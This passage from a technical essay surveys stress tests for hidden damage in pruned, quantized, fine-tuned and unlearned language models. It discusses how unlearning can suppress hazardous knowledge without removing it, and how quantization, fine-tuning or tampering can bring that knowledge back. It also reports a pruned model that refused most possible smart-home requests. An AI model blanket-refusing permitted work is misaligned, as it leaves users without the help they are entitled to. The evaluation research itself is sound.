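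At the tightest token caps, the test mainly measures which model finishes its responses. In *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026), 78 to 100% of the original models' responses were unfinished at a cap of 1,024 tokens, and unfinished responses counted as wrong.

Even with a well-chosen cap, a drop in performance has a serious alternative explanation, because models that normally write more tend to lose more. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped the output of six models whose usual responses averaged between 4,844 and 18,099 tokens. How much of its performance each model kept was more closely related to its usual response length than to its usual accuracy.

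Fine-tuning can create such a difference in length. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is a version of Phi-4 fine-tuned to reason at length. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), it averaged 6,066 tokens per answer, and a cap of 1,024 cut its accuracy from 72.2% to 53.5%. The accuracy of models that don't reason at length stayed fairly stable under caps. Phi-4 averaged only 379 tokens, so a cap of 1,024 would rarely have interrupted it. The extra loss shows that the fine-tuned model needs more tokens to finish its answers, but it doesn't show that the model is making up for damage.

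To tell whether a model needs a long trace or is just wordy, the evaluator can stop each trace at the cap, ask for a final answer, and check whether the trace already contained the right one. If it did, the rest of the usual trace was probably unnecessary. If the original model usually reaches the right answer by the cap and the modified model usually doesn't, the case for compensation is stronger.

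#### When a cap hides the damage

Pruning can also damage a model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning. A cap on reasoning length then hides the loss, because it keeps the original model from benefiting too. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and tested it on tasks including competition math and graduate-level science questions, with budgets from 512 to 8,192 reasoning tokens.

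With one layer removed, the model still improved as its reasoning budget grew, but with two or three removed, its accuracy was much lower and stayed nearly flat while the original's kept rising. An evaluator who compared the models only at the smallest budget would have underestimated the damage, and one who calculated how much more accuracy a cap took from the pruned model than from the original could have got a negative number. The right stress test for this kind of damage is a harder problem with a larger reasoning budget. Lucas and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their tightest token limit hurt the original model more than the pruned one.

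Wang and colleagues also tried repair training with up to 10,000 worked solutions. It helped the models with two or three layers removed, but they remained far below the original, and the gap still widened as the budget grew.

The repair also removed a visible sign of the damage. After one pruning method removed two layers, every sampled trace repeated some long phrase at least ten times, compared with a tenth of the original model's traces. Repair training reduced this share to zero. When Wang and colleagues read traces from a smaller model repaired in the same way, they found that it no longer repeated itself word for word but still repeated the same faulty steps. An evaluator who relied on verbatim repetition and trace length could have concluded that the repair had worked.

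### Taking away tools and documents

A model that has lost facts can find them in a document, and one that has lost arithmetic can run a calculator. Removing these aids from both the damaged model and the original blocks those routes. Jaiswal and colleagues found that a pruned chatbot stayed close to its original performance at much higher levels of pruning when they supplied text containing the answers.

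The same reasoning supports removing tools. The evaluator should also delete the tool's description from the prompt, because a model that keeps calling a missing tool will fail for a reason unrelated to arithmetic. The original model should be tested without tools too, since it may have learned in training to depend on them. If users will always have the tool, a larger drop than the original model's matters only during an outage.

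### Putting several tasks in one prompt

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) put several problems in one prompt and told the model to answer them one by one. They rotated the problems so that each appeared once in every position. The models they tested include R1-7B, an open reasoning model, and versions of it that other developers had trained further. The table gives accuracy on single problems and average accuracy on several at once (three to nine for MATH-500, three to twelve for GSM8K).

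| Model | MATH-500, single | MATH-500, several | Extra loss | GSM8K, single | GSM8K, several | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B (original) | 93.0% | 66.8% | | 89.5% | 89.1% | |
| AReaL-boba-RL-7B | 95.0% | 60.8% | 8.0 | 91.7% | 77.8% | 13.4 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 93.2% | 61.7% | 5.2 | 88.1% | 82.7% | 4.9 |
| Efficient-R1-7B | 88.2% | 76.4% | −14.5 | 88.0% | 80.4% | 7.1 |

On MATH-500, AReaL and Light-R1 both scored slightly above the original model with one problem per prompt and below it with several, so a ceiling can't explain the result. Someone who saw only the single-problem scores would have thought that the further training had improved both models. But on AIME24, a set of 30 harder competition problems, AReaL was still ahead of the original with several problems in the prompt, at 21.4% against 16.5%.

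Efficient-R1, which was trained to write shorter solutions, lost far less than the original model on MATH-500, which suggests that long traces cause much of the loss there. Pan and colleagues found that weaker models often spent a large part of their reasoning on the first problem. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Efficient-R1 lost more than the original on GSM8K. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made little difference.

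The comparison with divided attention fits these results poorly. The original R1-7B handled up to twelve school math problems at once with an average loss of only 0.4 points, so extra problems did not act as a general strain. Many of the failures on harder problems had specific causes. On AIME24, endless repetition and cut-off output accounted for 48.9% of a small Light-R1 model's errors, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 often skipped questions.

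The extra losses of AReaL and Light-R1 are therefore good evidence of a masked loss, but weaker evidence of compensation. Their training may simply have made them worse at handling several problems at once, which a test of single problems doesn't measure. Evaluators can learn more by scoring each position separately. If the modified model scores lower only on later problems, it is probably using too much of its output on the first or skipping the rest. If it also scores lower on the first problem, that would suggest the others are interfering with it.

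#### Mixed requests and blanket refusal

A second request can also block the much cruder route of giving the same response to everything. In their smart-home tests, Zhang and colleagues included requests that the models should refuse because the system could not carry them out, such as operating a device the house didn't have. They also counted how often the models refused requests that were possible.

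The unpruned Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of the possible requests. After one method pruned 50% of it, the pruned model refused 80.8% of them, even with repair training. It also refused 99.9% of the impossible requests, so a test containing only those would have given a nearly perfect score to a model that had lost most of its usefulness.

When a request combines a possible action with an impossible one, the model has to do the possible part and reject the other, so neither blanket refusal nor blanket compliance works. Of the request types that Zhang and colleagues studied, these mixed requests lost the most accuracy, about 10.3 points for each additional 10% of pruning. They also need repeat runs because their results vary. When the researchers ran an unpruned model three times with some randomness, 18.4% of the mixed requests changed between right and wrong, compared with 7.1% of the impossible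 ones.

### Long and distracting inputs

In a short text, a damaged model may find the right passage by rough matching because little else resembles it. A long text with many similar entries should make that method fail. Mekala and colleagues' tests use such texts. In one test, the model must return the random 32-character code that belongs to a particular key and ignore the codes of other keys.

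One study tested five Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with five quantization methods. At 8,000 tokens, all the quantized versions did about as well as the originals. At 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the 8-bit versions lost less than 5 points on average, but some of the 4-bit versions lost far more. BNB-nf4 lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score by 30.7 points across the two longer lengths. A short retrieval test would have detected almost none of these losses.

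The loss depended heavily on the model. In a multilingual version of the test, BNB-nf4 lowered Llama-3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised Qwen-2.5 72B's by 0.6. The loss also varied by language. The 4-bit methods lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English, but BNB-nf4 lowered it by 14 points in other languages with plenty of training text. An evaluator who combines long inputs with a less common language may find losses that neither condition would show clearly alone, but would need to test each separately to know which caused them.

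It is less certain that long inputs work by blocking a substitute route. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in how a model tracks word positions may build up over a long text. If so, the damage grows with length, and the model needn't have been compensating on short texts. To test for rough matching, the evaluator can keep the length fixed and compare irrelevant filler with entries that closely resemble the target. If the modified model falls further behind only with the similar entries, rough matching is the better explanation.

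A poor quantization recipe can also cause a large loss. The default 8-bit GPTQ recipe noticeably lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B, and changing the recipe restored that accuracy. Trying another recipe is worthwhile before concluding that a model can't be quantized safely.

### Longer chains of steps

A substitute route that is slightly less reliable may do well on a single step but fail on a twenty-step problem, because small error rates add up. This extra loss matters to users, but any small increase in the error rate would produce it, with or without a substitute route.

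The results for compressed models fit this pattern. When von Rad and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with AWQ, its score fell by only 0.2 points on MMLU, which requires few steps, but by 3.5 points on school math problems and 8.2 points on the harder problems of MATH-500.

Agents show a similar contrast. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested compressed models on parts of an agent's work, such as planning workflows and using tools, and on whole tasks in simulated environments, including science experiments and text-based games. Quantization to 4 bits lowered performance by 1 to 3% on planning and tool use, but by 10 to 15% on the whole tasks.

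Both comparisons use different tests for the short and long tasks, so the number of steps isn't the only thing that changes. Dong and colleagues also used small whole-task tests, with 20 to 90 tasks or environments each. They found that compression hurt answers in JSON, a structured data format, more than answers in plain text, so format errors may account for some losses in agents too.

An evaluator can isolate the effect of length by building long tasks from individual steps that both models complete reliably. In a chain of sums, for example, each answer can become the first number in the next sum. The evaluator should use each model's accuracy on single steps to calculate how many chains it would complete if its errors were independent. If the modified model completes far fewer, it has a problem beyond ordinary step errors, such as losing track of earlier results. Correcting its intermediate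 answers on half of the chains would show how much of the loss comes from carrying errors forward.

### Unfamiliar wording

Fine-tuning and repair training can teach a model to recognize the phrasing of a test. Dhoka and colleagues, for instance, repaired their pruned models with math problems from the same collection as the test. Rewriting the test problems with different names, sentence order and format, but the same numbers and reasoning, would show whether the recovered score depends on familiar wording. The evaluator would also need to check that the original model scores about the same on both versions.

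The evidence for this stress test is indirect and comes mainly from Khan and Tiwari's imperfect comparison of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The evaluator should rewrite only questions that the original model answers reliably. Rewriting can accidentally make a question ambiguous, so someone should read the rewritten questions that only the modified model gets wrong.

### Small random disturbance

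Adding a little random noise to both models' weights is the closest counterpart to midazolam. This could expose a model whose correct answers have thin margins, or one that has already used up much of its capacity for self-repair. The second possibility is plausible because Gupta and colleagues found that damage to ten heads used up most of the suppression that their small model could release.

The evaluator should scale the noise to the typical size of the weights in each matrix and repeat the test with several random draws. The noise should be just strong enough to lower the original model's score by a few points, because a strong disturbance brings every score near its minimum. Wang and colleagues saw this when they raised the sampling temperature of their pruned models to 2, which makes the models much more likely to choose unlikely tokens. Accuracy on competition math fell to almost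 zero whether one or two layers were missing.

An extra loss under noise shows that the modified model is fragile, but not why. In the sedation studies, a second drug helped to rule out general impairment. An evaluator can make a similar check by applying the same noise to capabilities that the modification should not have affected. If the model loses as much on those as on the capability in question, it has become fragile in general. If it loses much more on the capability in question, that capability is worth testing further with the other stresses.

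Noise can also raise a score. Mekala and colleagues cite work in which 4-bit quantization, which slightly changes the weights, reversed the effects of unlearning.

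## Checking an unlearned model for side losses and for suppressed knowledge

Developers who prune or quantize a model want it to lose nothing, while those who make it unlearn something want it to lose only that. An evaluator of an unlearned model can therefore miss the loss of harmless knowledge that no test covered, or fail to notice that the model still holds the knowledge the developer believes is gone. The fifth check tests for both errors.

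### Harmless questions close to the target

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, call an unintended loss of harmless knowledge a knowledge hole. A question reveals a hole if it is sensible, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the material the model was supposed to forget doesn't contain the answer. The last condition excludes intended losses. For example, a model made to forget material on mixing two dangerous chemicals should still be able to explain how to mix ingredients for a cake.

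The researchers tested four unlearning methods. Three of them (LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD) penalize the model for producing the answers in 50 harmful examples on subjects such as drugs and weapons, and also train it on harmless material to limit the damage. The researchers continued this training until a classifier found no harmful content in the model's answers. The fourth method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous biology texts. For this method, the researchers used a model released by its developers.

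To get questions near the target, they had another language model pick four or five keywords from each harmful text and write harmless questions about them. After they removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forgotten material, 161 questions remained for the first three methods and 105 for RMU. A language model then graded the answers from 1 to 10. Answers that scored 1, called "very poor" below, were typically incomplete or gibberish.

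| Method | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after | Very poor answers, keyword questions | Very poor answers, searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5%, 51.2% | 6.70, 5.08 | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| GAKL | 53.5%, 51.6% | 6.70, 5.49 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPOGD | 53.5%, 53.6% | 6.70, 6.04 | 31.7% | 82.3% |
| RMU | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.26, 6.96 | 45.7% | 98.7% |

The original models gave no very poor answers to the keyword questions. After GAKL, three quarters of the answers were very poor, although MMLU accuracy had fallen by only 1.9 points. Part of this gap comes from the answer support MMLU gives by listing the options. On MT-Bench, where models write their own replies, the decline after GAKL and LLMU was large enough for a careful evaluator to notice. But MT-Bench can also miss damage. When the researchers repeated LLMU with a gentler setting that updated all the weights,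 the MT-Bench score barely changed (6.70 to 6.62), yet about 24% of the answers to keyword questions were very poor. The damage varied a lot between the three models they trained this way.

Many of these failures look more like broken writing than missing facts. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model wrote "here" over and over. The average fluency of its answers to the keyword questions fell from 4.75 to 1.62 out of 5. The evaluator therefore has to read some of the failures, as after fine-tuning.

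Most of the damage from LLMU came late in the training. After 600 steps, the model still gave harmful answers to two of the 50 harmful examples (4%), and only 0.6% of its keyword answers were very poor. After 740 steps, the harmful answers had stopped, but 38.5% of the keyword answers were very poor. If a developer has saved earlier versions of a model, an evaluator can run the same questions on them to see how much damage the last stage of unlearning did.

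### Questions kept because the model failed them

Keyword questions cover only topics near the target. To search more widely, Ko and colleagues trained a second language model to find questions that the unlearned model answered badly. The second model wrote a question, the unlearned model answered it, and a judge set the reward. The reward was 10, the maximum, if a sensible question got a gibberish answer, lower if the answer was better, and zero if the question was invalid. Extra rewards for variety discouraged repetition. The researchers collected every question that scored 10, removed invalid questions and near-duplicates, and kept 75 for RMU and 300 to 350 for each of the other methods.

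The RMU model gave very poor answers to 74 of its 75 questions (98.7%). The researchers had kept these questions because the model had failed them, so a rate close to 100% was almost certain and does not show how often users would meet a failure. The 75.2% for GAKL is closer to a real failure rate, because the researchers wrote those questions without reference to any unlearned model's answers. But it applies only to questions built from keywords in harmful texts, and GAKL was the worst of the four methods.

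The searched questions also match the definition of a hole less closely. The original model didn't answer all of them well, averaging only about 6 out of 10 on those for the three methods other than RMU.

The search is more useful for showing where to test. After RMU, the failures stayed close to the target, in subjects such as virology and vaccines, but after the other methods they spread to cooking, history, folklore and entertainment. Some of that spread may reflect the starting questions, many of which came from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. The RMU search, though, also started from general encyclopedia questions and still ended up in biology. Evaluators should therefore concentrate on the specialist field around the target when a model was unlearned with RMU, and test ordinary subjects as well when it was unlearned with one of the other methods.

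The holes were hard to fill. When Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model on the questions they had found, it stopped giving very poor answers to the keyword questions. But harmful answers returned for 10% of the harmful examples with one form of training and 90% with the other, and a new search found new holes. They also added the questions to the material that unlearning had to preserve, then repeated the unlearning. Harmful answers did not return, but a new search still found many failures in each of three rounds.

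### Harmless tasks that share a form with the target

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for holes in models that accept images and defines closeness to the target differently. The researchers identified patterns in the harmful answers that also appear in harmless ones, such as a step-by-step layout or a phrase like "fill A with B". They then wrote harmless tasks, each with a harmless image, that called for the same patterns.

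After RMU, the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B lost more than 79% of its answer quality on these tasks, while its scores on standard tests fell only modestly. The researchers had chosen science questions, well separated from the harmful material, as the material that training had to preserve. That probably left the patterns near the target unprotected.

These tasks complement the keyword questions because they measure the loss of a way of answering more than the loss of a subject. If a model has unlearned instructions for making weapons, the evaluator should ask it harmless questions about chemistry and also ask for step-by-step instructions for repairing a bicycle. The evaluator should count refusals separately because, like the default behaviors in *CapTrack*, they may reflect unwillingness rather than inability.

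Results from You and colleagues give some reason to doubt Ko and colleagues' suggestion that removing knowledge inevitably damages related knowledge. When You and colleagues shielded the shared patterns during unlearning, the model kept over 98% of its original answer quality, and none of the harmful requests in their test succeeded. However, a model that refuses all the harmful requests in a test may still have the knowledge needed to answer them.

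### Why questions can't show that knowledge is gone

In toy networks, a small change can be enough to hide a capability without removing it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies small networks that report which features are present in an input, after further training has stopped them from reporting one feature. In some of the networks, changing a single constant in the output was enough to make them detect that feature again. In others, no such change worked. The suppressed output was small in both cases, so an evaluator couldn't use it to tell the two kinds of network apart.

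Asking a language model more questions runs into the same problem. In *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, a joint project with the UK government's AI Security Institute, Che, Casper and colleagues point out that a set of questions can reveal only the behavior those questions trigger. The model could therefore give worse answers than any the evaluator sees. If the developer publishes the weights, users can also alter the model itself.

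The researchers compared five input-based attacks for eliciting harmful capabilities with six tampering attacks, which changed the model's weights or internal activity. Fine-tuning undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. The success of the tampering attacks also gave a conservative estimate of how well other input-based attacks would work, so tampering is useful to evaluators even if users will never have access to the weights.

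Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested which kinds of evidence can distinguish hidden knowledge from absent knowledge. He taught two small models the birth cities of 108 invented people, then made them unlearn 48 of the cities. For comparison, he trained models that never saw those 48 facts. He also built models that certainly still held those facts, by freezing the lower layers, which encoded the cities, and letting the unlearning change only the upper layers.

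He measured how well each test separated the models that suppressed the facts from those that had never learned them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the models for the birth cities scored only 0.51 to 0.58, even with reworded questions. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the city from the model's internal state, scored 0.81 to 0.89 at the last layer.

The easiest sign to check was the probability that a model gave to the forgotten answer. A model that never learned where someone was born should not give the true city an especially low probability. In the larger of the two models, the never-taught version gave the true city an average log-probability of −11.4. The versions known to be suppressing the facts averaged about −70, and versions unlearned with a common method called NPO were 23 to 46 below the never-taught version. Some of this was general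 damage, because the cities of people whom no model had learned about also became less likely. But in every unlearned model, the probability of the forgotten cities fell further. If a model gives the right answer a lower probability than any wrong one, someone can find the right answer by looking for the least likely one.

### How rounding can bring knowledge back

An unlearned model can also regain knowledge when someone merely compresses it. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values:

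stored value = step × round(weight / step)

Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.0531 to 0.0512. Rounding with a step of 0.02 turns every weight between 0.05 and 0.07 into 0.06, which erases the change from unlearning. With a step sixteen times smaller, roughly what 8 bits would give instead of 4, the original weight becomes 0.0525 and the unlearned one 0.05125, so the two still differ.

Unlearning often makes only small changes to a model's weights because larger ones would damage the rest of the model. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* that if most weights stay within the same rounding interval, the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Forgetting That Sticks* that typical changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than a 4-bit quantization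 step.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first reported that quantizing an unlearned model can restore the knowledge it was meant to lose. In one example, quantization brought the share of knowledge retained back to about 89%. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied models that had unlearned a set of news articles. At full precision, these models kept on average about 13% of what the original model had retained of the articles, and at 4 bits they kept about 54%. The averages match the paper's scores for reproducing the articles word for word.

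Scores on questions about the articles rose as well. For one method, they went from 28.9 to 50.1 on articles the model should have forgotten, and from 34.2 to 47.7 on articles it should have remembered. Rounding had undone some of the side losses along with the unlearning.

Quantization doesn't reliably restore forgotten knowledge. In tests by Abitante and colleagues, 4-bit models mostly scored no higher on the forgotten material than full-precision ones, though several of those models had forgotten little in the first place. Sadhu and colleagues tested six existing unlearning methods on two models with questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Quantization changed accuracy by no more than 2 points in 26 of the 36 combinations of method, model and subject, and the largest rise was 13.3 points.

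Rounding may explain some of the variation. If unlearning moves every weight by a hundredth of a step, about one weight in a hundred will cross a rounding boundary and move by a whole step, while the rest round to the same values as before. Whether those few large shifts are enough to keep the answer hidden may depend on the model and the method.

The evaluator should test the quantized version if that is what people will use. Quantization rounds the model's weights, which adds no information about the forgotten subject, so if correct answers return more often than guessing would explain, the unlearned model must still have held the knowledge. The knowledge may still be there even if correct answers don't return.

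### Relearning speed as evidence

Psychologists faced a similar problem with human memory long ago. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of meaningless syllables, let time pass and then learned them again. Relearning took less time than the first learning had, even when he could no longer recite a list. He called the difference savings:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

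In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Plaut found a related effect in small artificial networks. They disrupted what a network had learned, then retrained it on only some of the lost items, and the omitted items improved too. This can happen because a network stores many items in the same weights. Damage to those weights impairs many items at once, and correcting the weights for a few items also helps the others.

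Evaluators can measure how much training an unlearned model needs to regain the target knowledge, or retrain it on half of the forgotten facts and test it on the other half. The second method, which Zheng and colleagues used with their invented biographies, is usually more convincing because the retraining never includes the facts in the test.

Fast relearning is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a capable model also learns new facts quickly. If a model that had never known the material could learn it in 20 steps, undoing unlearning in 16 would be weak evidence of suppressed knowledge. The comparison model should be as similar as possible except that it never learned the target, and it should get the same amount of retraining on the same material.

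*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) makes this comparison for several skills. In chess models, the skill was handling positions in which the king is in check. Models that had never trained on such positions needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had once had it needed to relearn it, although both started with the same probability of choosing a legal move. In Ebbinghaus's terms, the earlier training saved 80 to 95% of the tokens. When training resumed without any such positions, models that had unlearned the skill regained most of it within 12 steps, while the never-trained models barely improved.

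The difference was much smaller for grammar. Models that had never trained on matching verbs to their subjects needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as those that had, so some learned faster. They may have picked up much of what they needed from other text. Relearning speed is therefore better evidence for specific facts and skills than for abilities a model can acquire indirectly.

Kaleem used the design with held-out facts and found that relearning and probes could give opposite results. He placed the larger model's results on a scale where 0 is a model that never learned the birth cities and 1 is a model that still knows them. After NPO, the probes gave 0.01 to 0.11 at a layer three quarters of the way through the model, which suggests that the facts were gone, but relearning gave 0.70 to 0.84. After RMU, the probes gave 0.00 and relearning gave 3.2. The relearning score exceeded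 1 because the model regained the facts faster than the original model improved under the same training.

Relearning deserves more weight here. The probe shows only that one simple way of reading the cities no longer works, while the retraining could not have taught the model the cities of people it left out. However, relearning distinguished individual people only weakly after NPO, scoring 0.58 to 0.61 where 0.5 is chance. The models were also small, and Kaleem had taught them the facts shortly before removing them. Results may differ for facts that appeared many times in a large model's main training.

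### When the comparison itself fails

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tools for testing unlearning in models that accept images. It compares relearning in the unlearned model and in a model trained only on the material to be kept, giving both the same examples and the same number of training steps. If the unlearned model recovers much more, the test before relearning probably overstated how much it had forgotten.

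Their results also show why the evaluator has to check that the comparison can detect a difference. On a scale where a higher score means less recovery, the model that had learned the target material scored 0.759 after relearning, and the one that never had scored 0.760. With scores this close, the test can't show which of the two an unlearned model resembles. The scores were probably so close because the first model had learned very little. It filled in 13.5% of the blanks in statements from the target material, compared with 12.5% for the model that had never seen it.

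A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has severely damaged its general abilities. The model with the highest relearning score, 0.997, came from a method that trains against the target answers and does nothing to protect other knowledge. That model scored zero on six of seven tests of general ability. The evaluator should therefore confirm that the unlearned model can still learn new facts of the same kind at a normal rate.

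Even in a working model, slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with ones retrained without the forgotten images. After a short relearning run, the unlearned models produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained models when the images were handwritten digits, but more when they were faces. An unlearned model could relearn more slowly than one that never knew the material because it starts further back. Kaleem's unlearned models, for example, gave the right answer a lower probability than the never-taught ones. The chess comparison avoided this problem by matching the starting points.

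Retraining a large model from scratch without the target is usually too expensive. Instead, the developer can prepare two matching sets of invented facts before the unlearning starts, teach the original model one set, and include that set in the unlearning. The evaluator then measures how quickly the unlearned model relearns that set and how quickly it learns the other. If it relearns the first set much faster, the method has probably hidden those facts without removing them. Similar rates are encouraging, but knowledge from the model's main training may be harder to remove than facts it learned recently.

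### Apparent forgetting after fine-tuning

A similar test can recover useful knowledge that a fine-tuned model seems to have forgotten. Zheng and colleagues repeated an experiment that trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on only ten examples, which gave it a new identity. Its score on a test of resisting harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They thought it implausible that so little training had erased everything the model had learned about safety, and their biography experiment confirmed that knowledge can survive a similar collapse in performance.

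Palit and colleagues have since recovered old facts without retraining on them. They took a language model fine-tuned on new facts and removed one direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix, and the model could recall old facts again. Because this edit taught the model nothing, the facts must have survived the fine-tuning. Most evaluators will find a short retraining run easier. If a model's performance on a subject collapses after fine-tuning, they can retrain a copy on a few of the old examples and test it on the rest before deciding that the developer must reteach the subject.

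## Deciding whether the signs add up to a masked loss

If a pruned model writes longer traces and its score drops more under a token limit, it may be compensating for damage, or it may only have become wordier. Before concluding that compensation is hiding damage, an evaluator has to show that the model has a deficit, that it is doing something to make up for it, and that this keeps its score up.

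### Measuring deficit, compensation and outcome separately

Researchers who study attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) have the same problem when students with ADHD get grades as good as other students'. Equal grades are necessary for compensation but not sufficient, because a student whose symptoms had gone away would get them too. Merkt, Reinelt and Petermann (2015), in *A framework of psychological compensation in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, complained that researchers often used the word "compensation" after the fact, to explain results they hadn't expected.

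Merkt and colleagues therefore ask for separate measurements of the deficit (such as ADHD symptoms), the compensation (such as study skills) and the outcome (such as grades). The researcher also has to show that the deficit is stable and that the compensation accounts for the equal outcome. The table gives the equivalent conditions for a modified model.

| What to show | In students with ADHD | In a modified model |
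|---|---|---|
| Equal outcome | Their grades match other students' | It matches the original on the ordinary test, with losses and gains balanced within each subject |
| Deficit | They still have symptoms | It does worse than the original on a task where the suspected substitute route can't help |
| Stable deficit | The symptoms persist over time or across conditions | The gap recurs in repeat runs and with reworded items |
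| Compensation | They have better study skills or put in more effort | It writes longer traces or retries more often on items both models get right |
| Link to the outcome | Students with the same symptoms but without these skills get worse grades | Blocking the substitute route opens a gap in the outcome |

Merkt and colleagues warn that extra effort is hard to measure separately from the deficit. If a researcher uses activity in one brain region as a sign of both, the result can't show which of them affected the outcome. Trace length has the same problem, so an evaluator can treat longer traces as compensation only after finding the deficit with a different test.

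They also don't count a more supportive environment as compensation, because it lowers the demand on the person. Multiple-choice options likewise lower the demand on a model, so the evaluator should check that the outcome is still equal when the model has to write its own answers.

An evaluator with access to the weights can also look for the deficit inside the network, but checking that the right parts are still there is not enough. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons. All 26 attention heads that earlier research had linked to the Mary-and-John task remained, but the name movers now favored the wrong name, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. Perplexity rose from 11.5 to 75. In a model that had lost 30% of its heads at random, perplexity rose further, to 140, but accuracy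 was higher, at 36.4%. Judged by perplexity, the first model therefore looked less damaged than the second, although both increases were large enough to lead an evaluator to reject both models.

### Other explanations for the same signs

The effect of an answer format on scores is easy to mistake for a capability loss. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and found a 3-point drop on commonsense questions in all 12 versions they checked. When they asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. Checking 12 versions didn't help them catch the mistake because they had tested every version in the same format.

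One fine-tuned Qwen model scored 9.6 points below its original in math, but only 0.2 points below among answers that ended with the requested line. The smaller gap may understate the loss if the model tended to omit the line on problems that were hard for it. Trace length can also depend on format, because Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in these models. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used a median of 640 tokens instead of 396, although its traces were only slightly longer in words.

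Splitting a score into parts can also show that the loss is real. When Thede and colleagues did this for citations, their fine-tuned models still cited sources about as often as before and in the right format, but they cited the wrong source more often, which a clearer instruction about format wouldn't fix.

Harder questions can also make a model appear to have a deficit. An early version of the Greek model scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones, but the English questions were easier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos at first took the gap to mean that the model reasoned worse in Greek. When they used the same questions and varied only the language of the trace, the difference was 1.4 points, well within chance.

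Run-to-run noise also changes answers. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) ran one experiment eight times with the same random seed and starting samples. Scores on 23 of 120 tasks varied because the outside service that ran the language model did not always return the same response.

Repeat runs of a finished model reveal that kind of noise, but not the effect of luck in training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned one model three times, changing only the random seed, and the resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They estimate that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two training recipes would take about 11 training runs of each. Someone judging one finished model doesn't need those extra runs, because a model made worse by bad luck in training is still worse for its users. But its score can still mislead. The 68.7% model left out the requested final line in 41%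 of its answers, so part of its drop may have come from formatting rather than lost ability.

The two models may also be running on different software. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, and found a spread of 4.8 points in overall quality and 9.5 points on competition math problems. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that changing only the program that runs a model often moved accuracy by several points. It also greatly changed how much text reasoning models wrote, so a software change can look like either a deficit or compensation. In *Dating the Model* (2026), even changing the date in Llama 3.1 8B's instructions moved its MMLU score about as much as shuffling the answer options did.

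The two models being compared need identical instructions, including the date, and the same software and hardware. A sign that comes and goes suggests a software problem, because damage to the weights would persist. The three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code affected different users at different times, which Anthropic said made them look like a broad but inconsistent decline.

A model that gets a little worse or slower at everything can also produce longer traces and extra losses. This general decline is still a loss worth reporting, but it isn't evidence of a substitute route. A control task of similar difficulty, like the sneakers in the experiments on face blindness, can reveal it. However, uniform decline is a poor default assumption. Wang and Bagci predicted how accurate compressed models would be on tasks left out of the calibration. Assuming that all tasks declined equally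 gave a median error of about 0.20, where a perfect score is 1. Accounting for which tasks were more fragile reduced the error to about 0.11.

After repair training, the capability may have truly recovered. Stroke researchers often leave open whether a patient has recovered or is compensating. *Quantifying Quality of Reaching Movements Longitudinally Post-Stroke* reviewed 32 studies that followed patients' arm movements over time, and none explicitly distinguished recovery from compensation. *These legs were made for propulsion* cites an international group of stroke researchers who acknowledged that clinical outcomes alone can't distinguish the two and recommended measuring the movements as well.

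For a model, the evaluator can repeat the deficit measurement after the repair. If that score has also returned to the original model's level, the model has probably recovered, unless the repair data included the same kind of item. Recovery can be partial. In *Peripheral Hypoarousal but Not Preparation-Vigilance Impairment Endures in ADHD Remission*, brain signals related to attention and preparation had returned to normal in people whose ADHD had remitted, but their low physiological arousal persisted.

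### An invented audit

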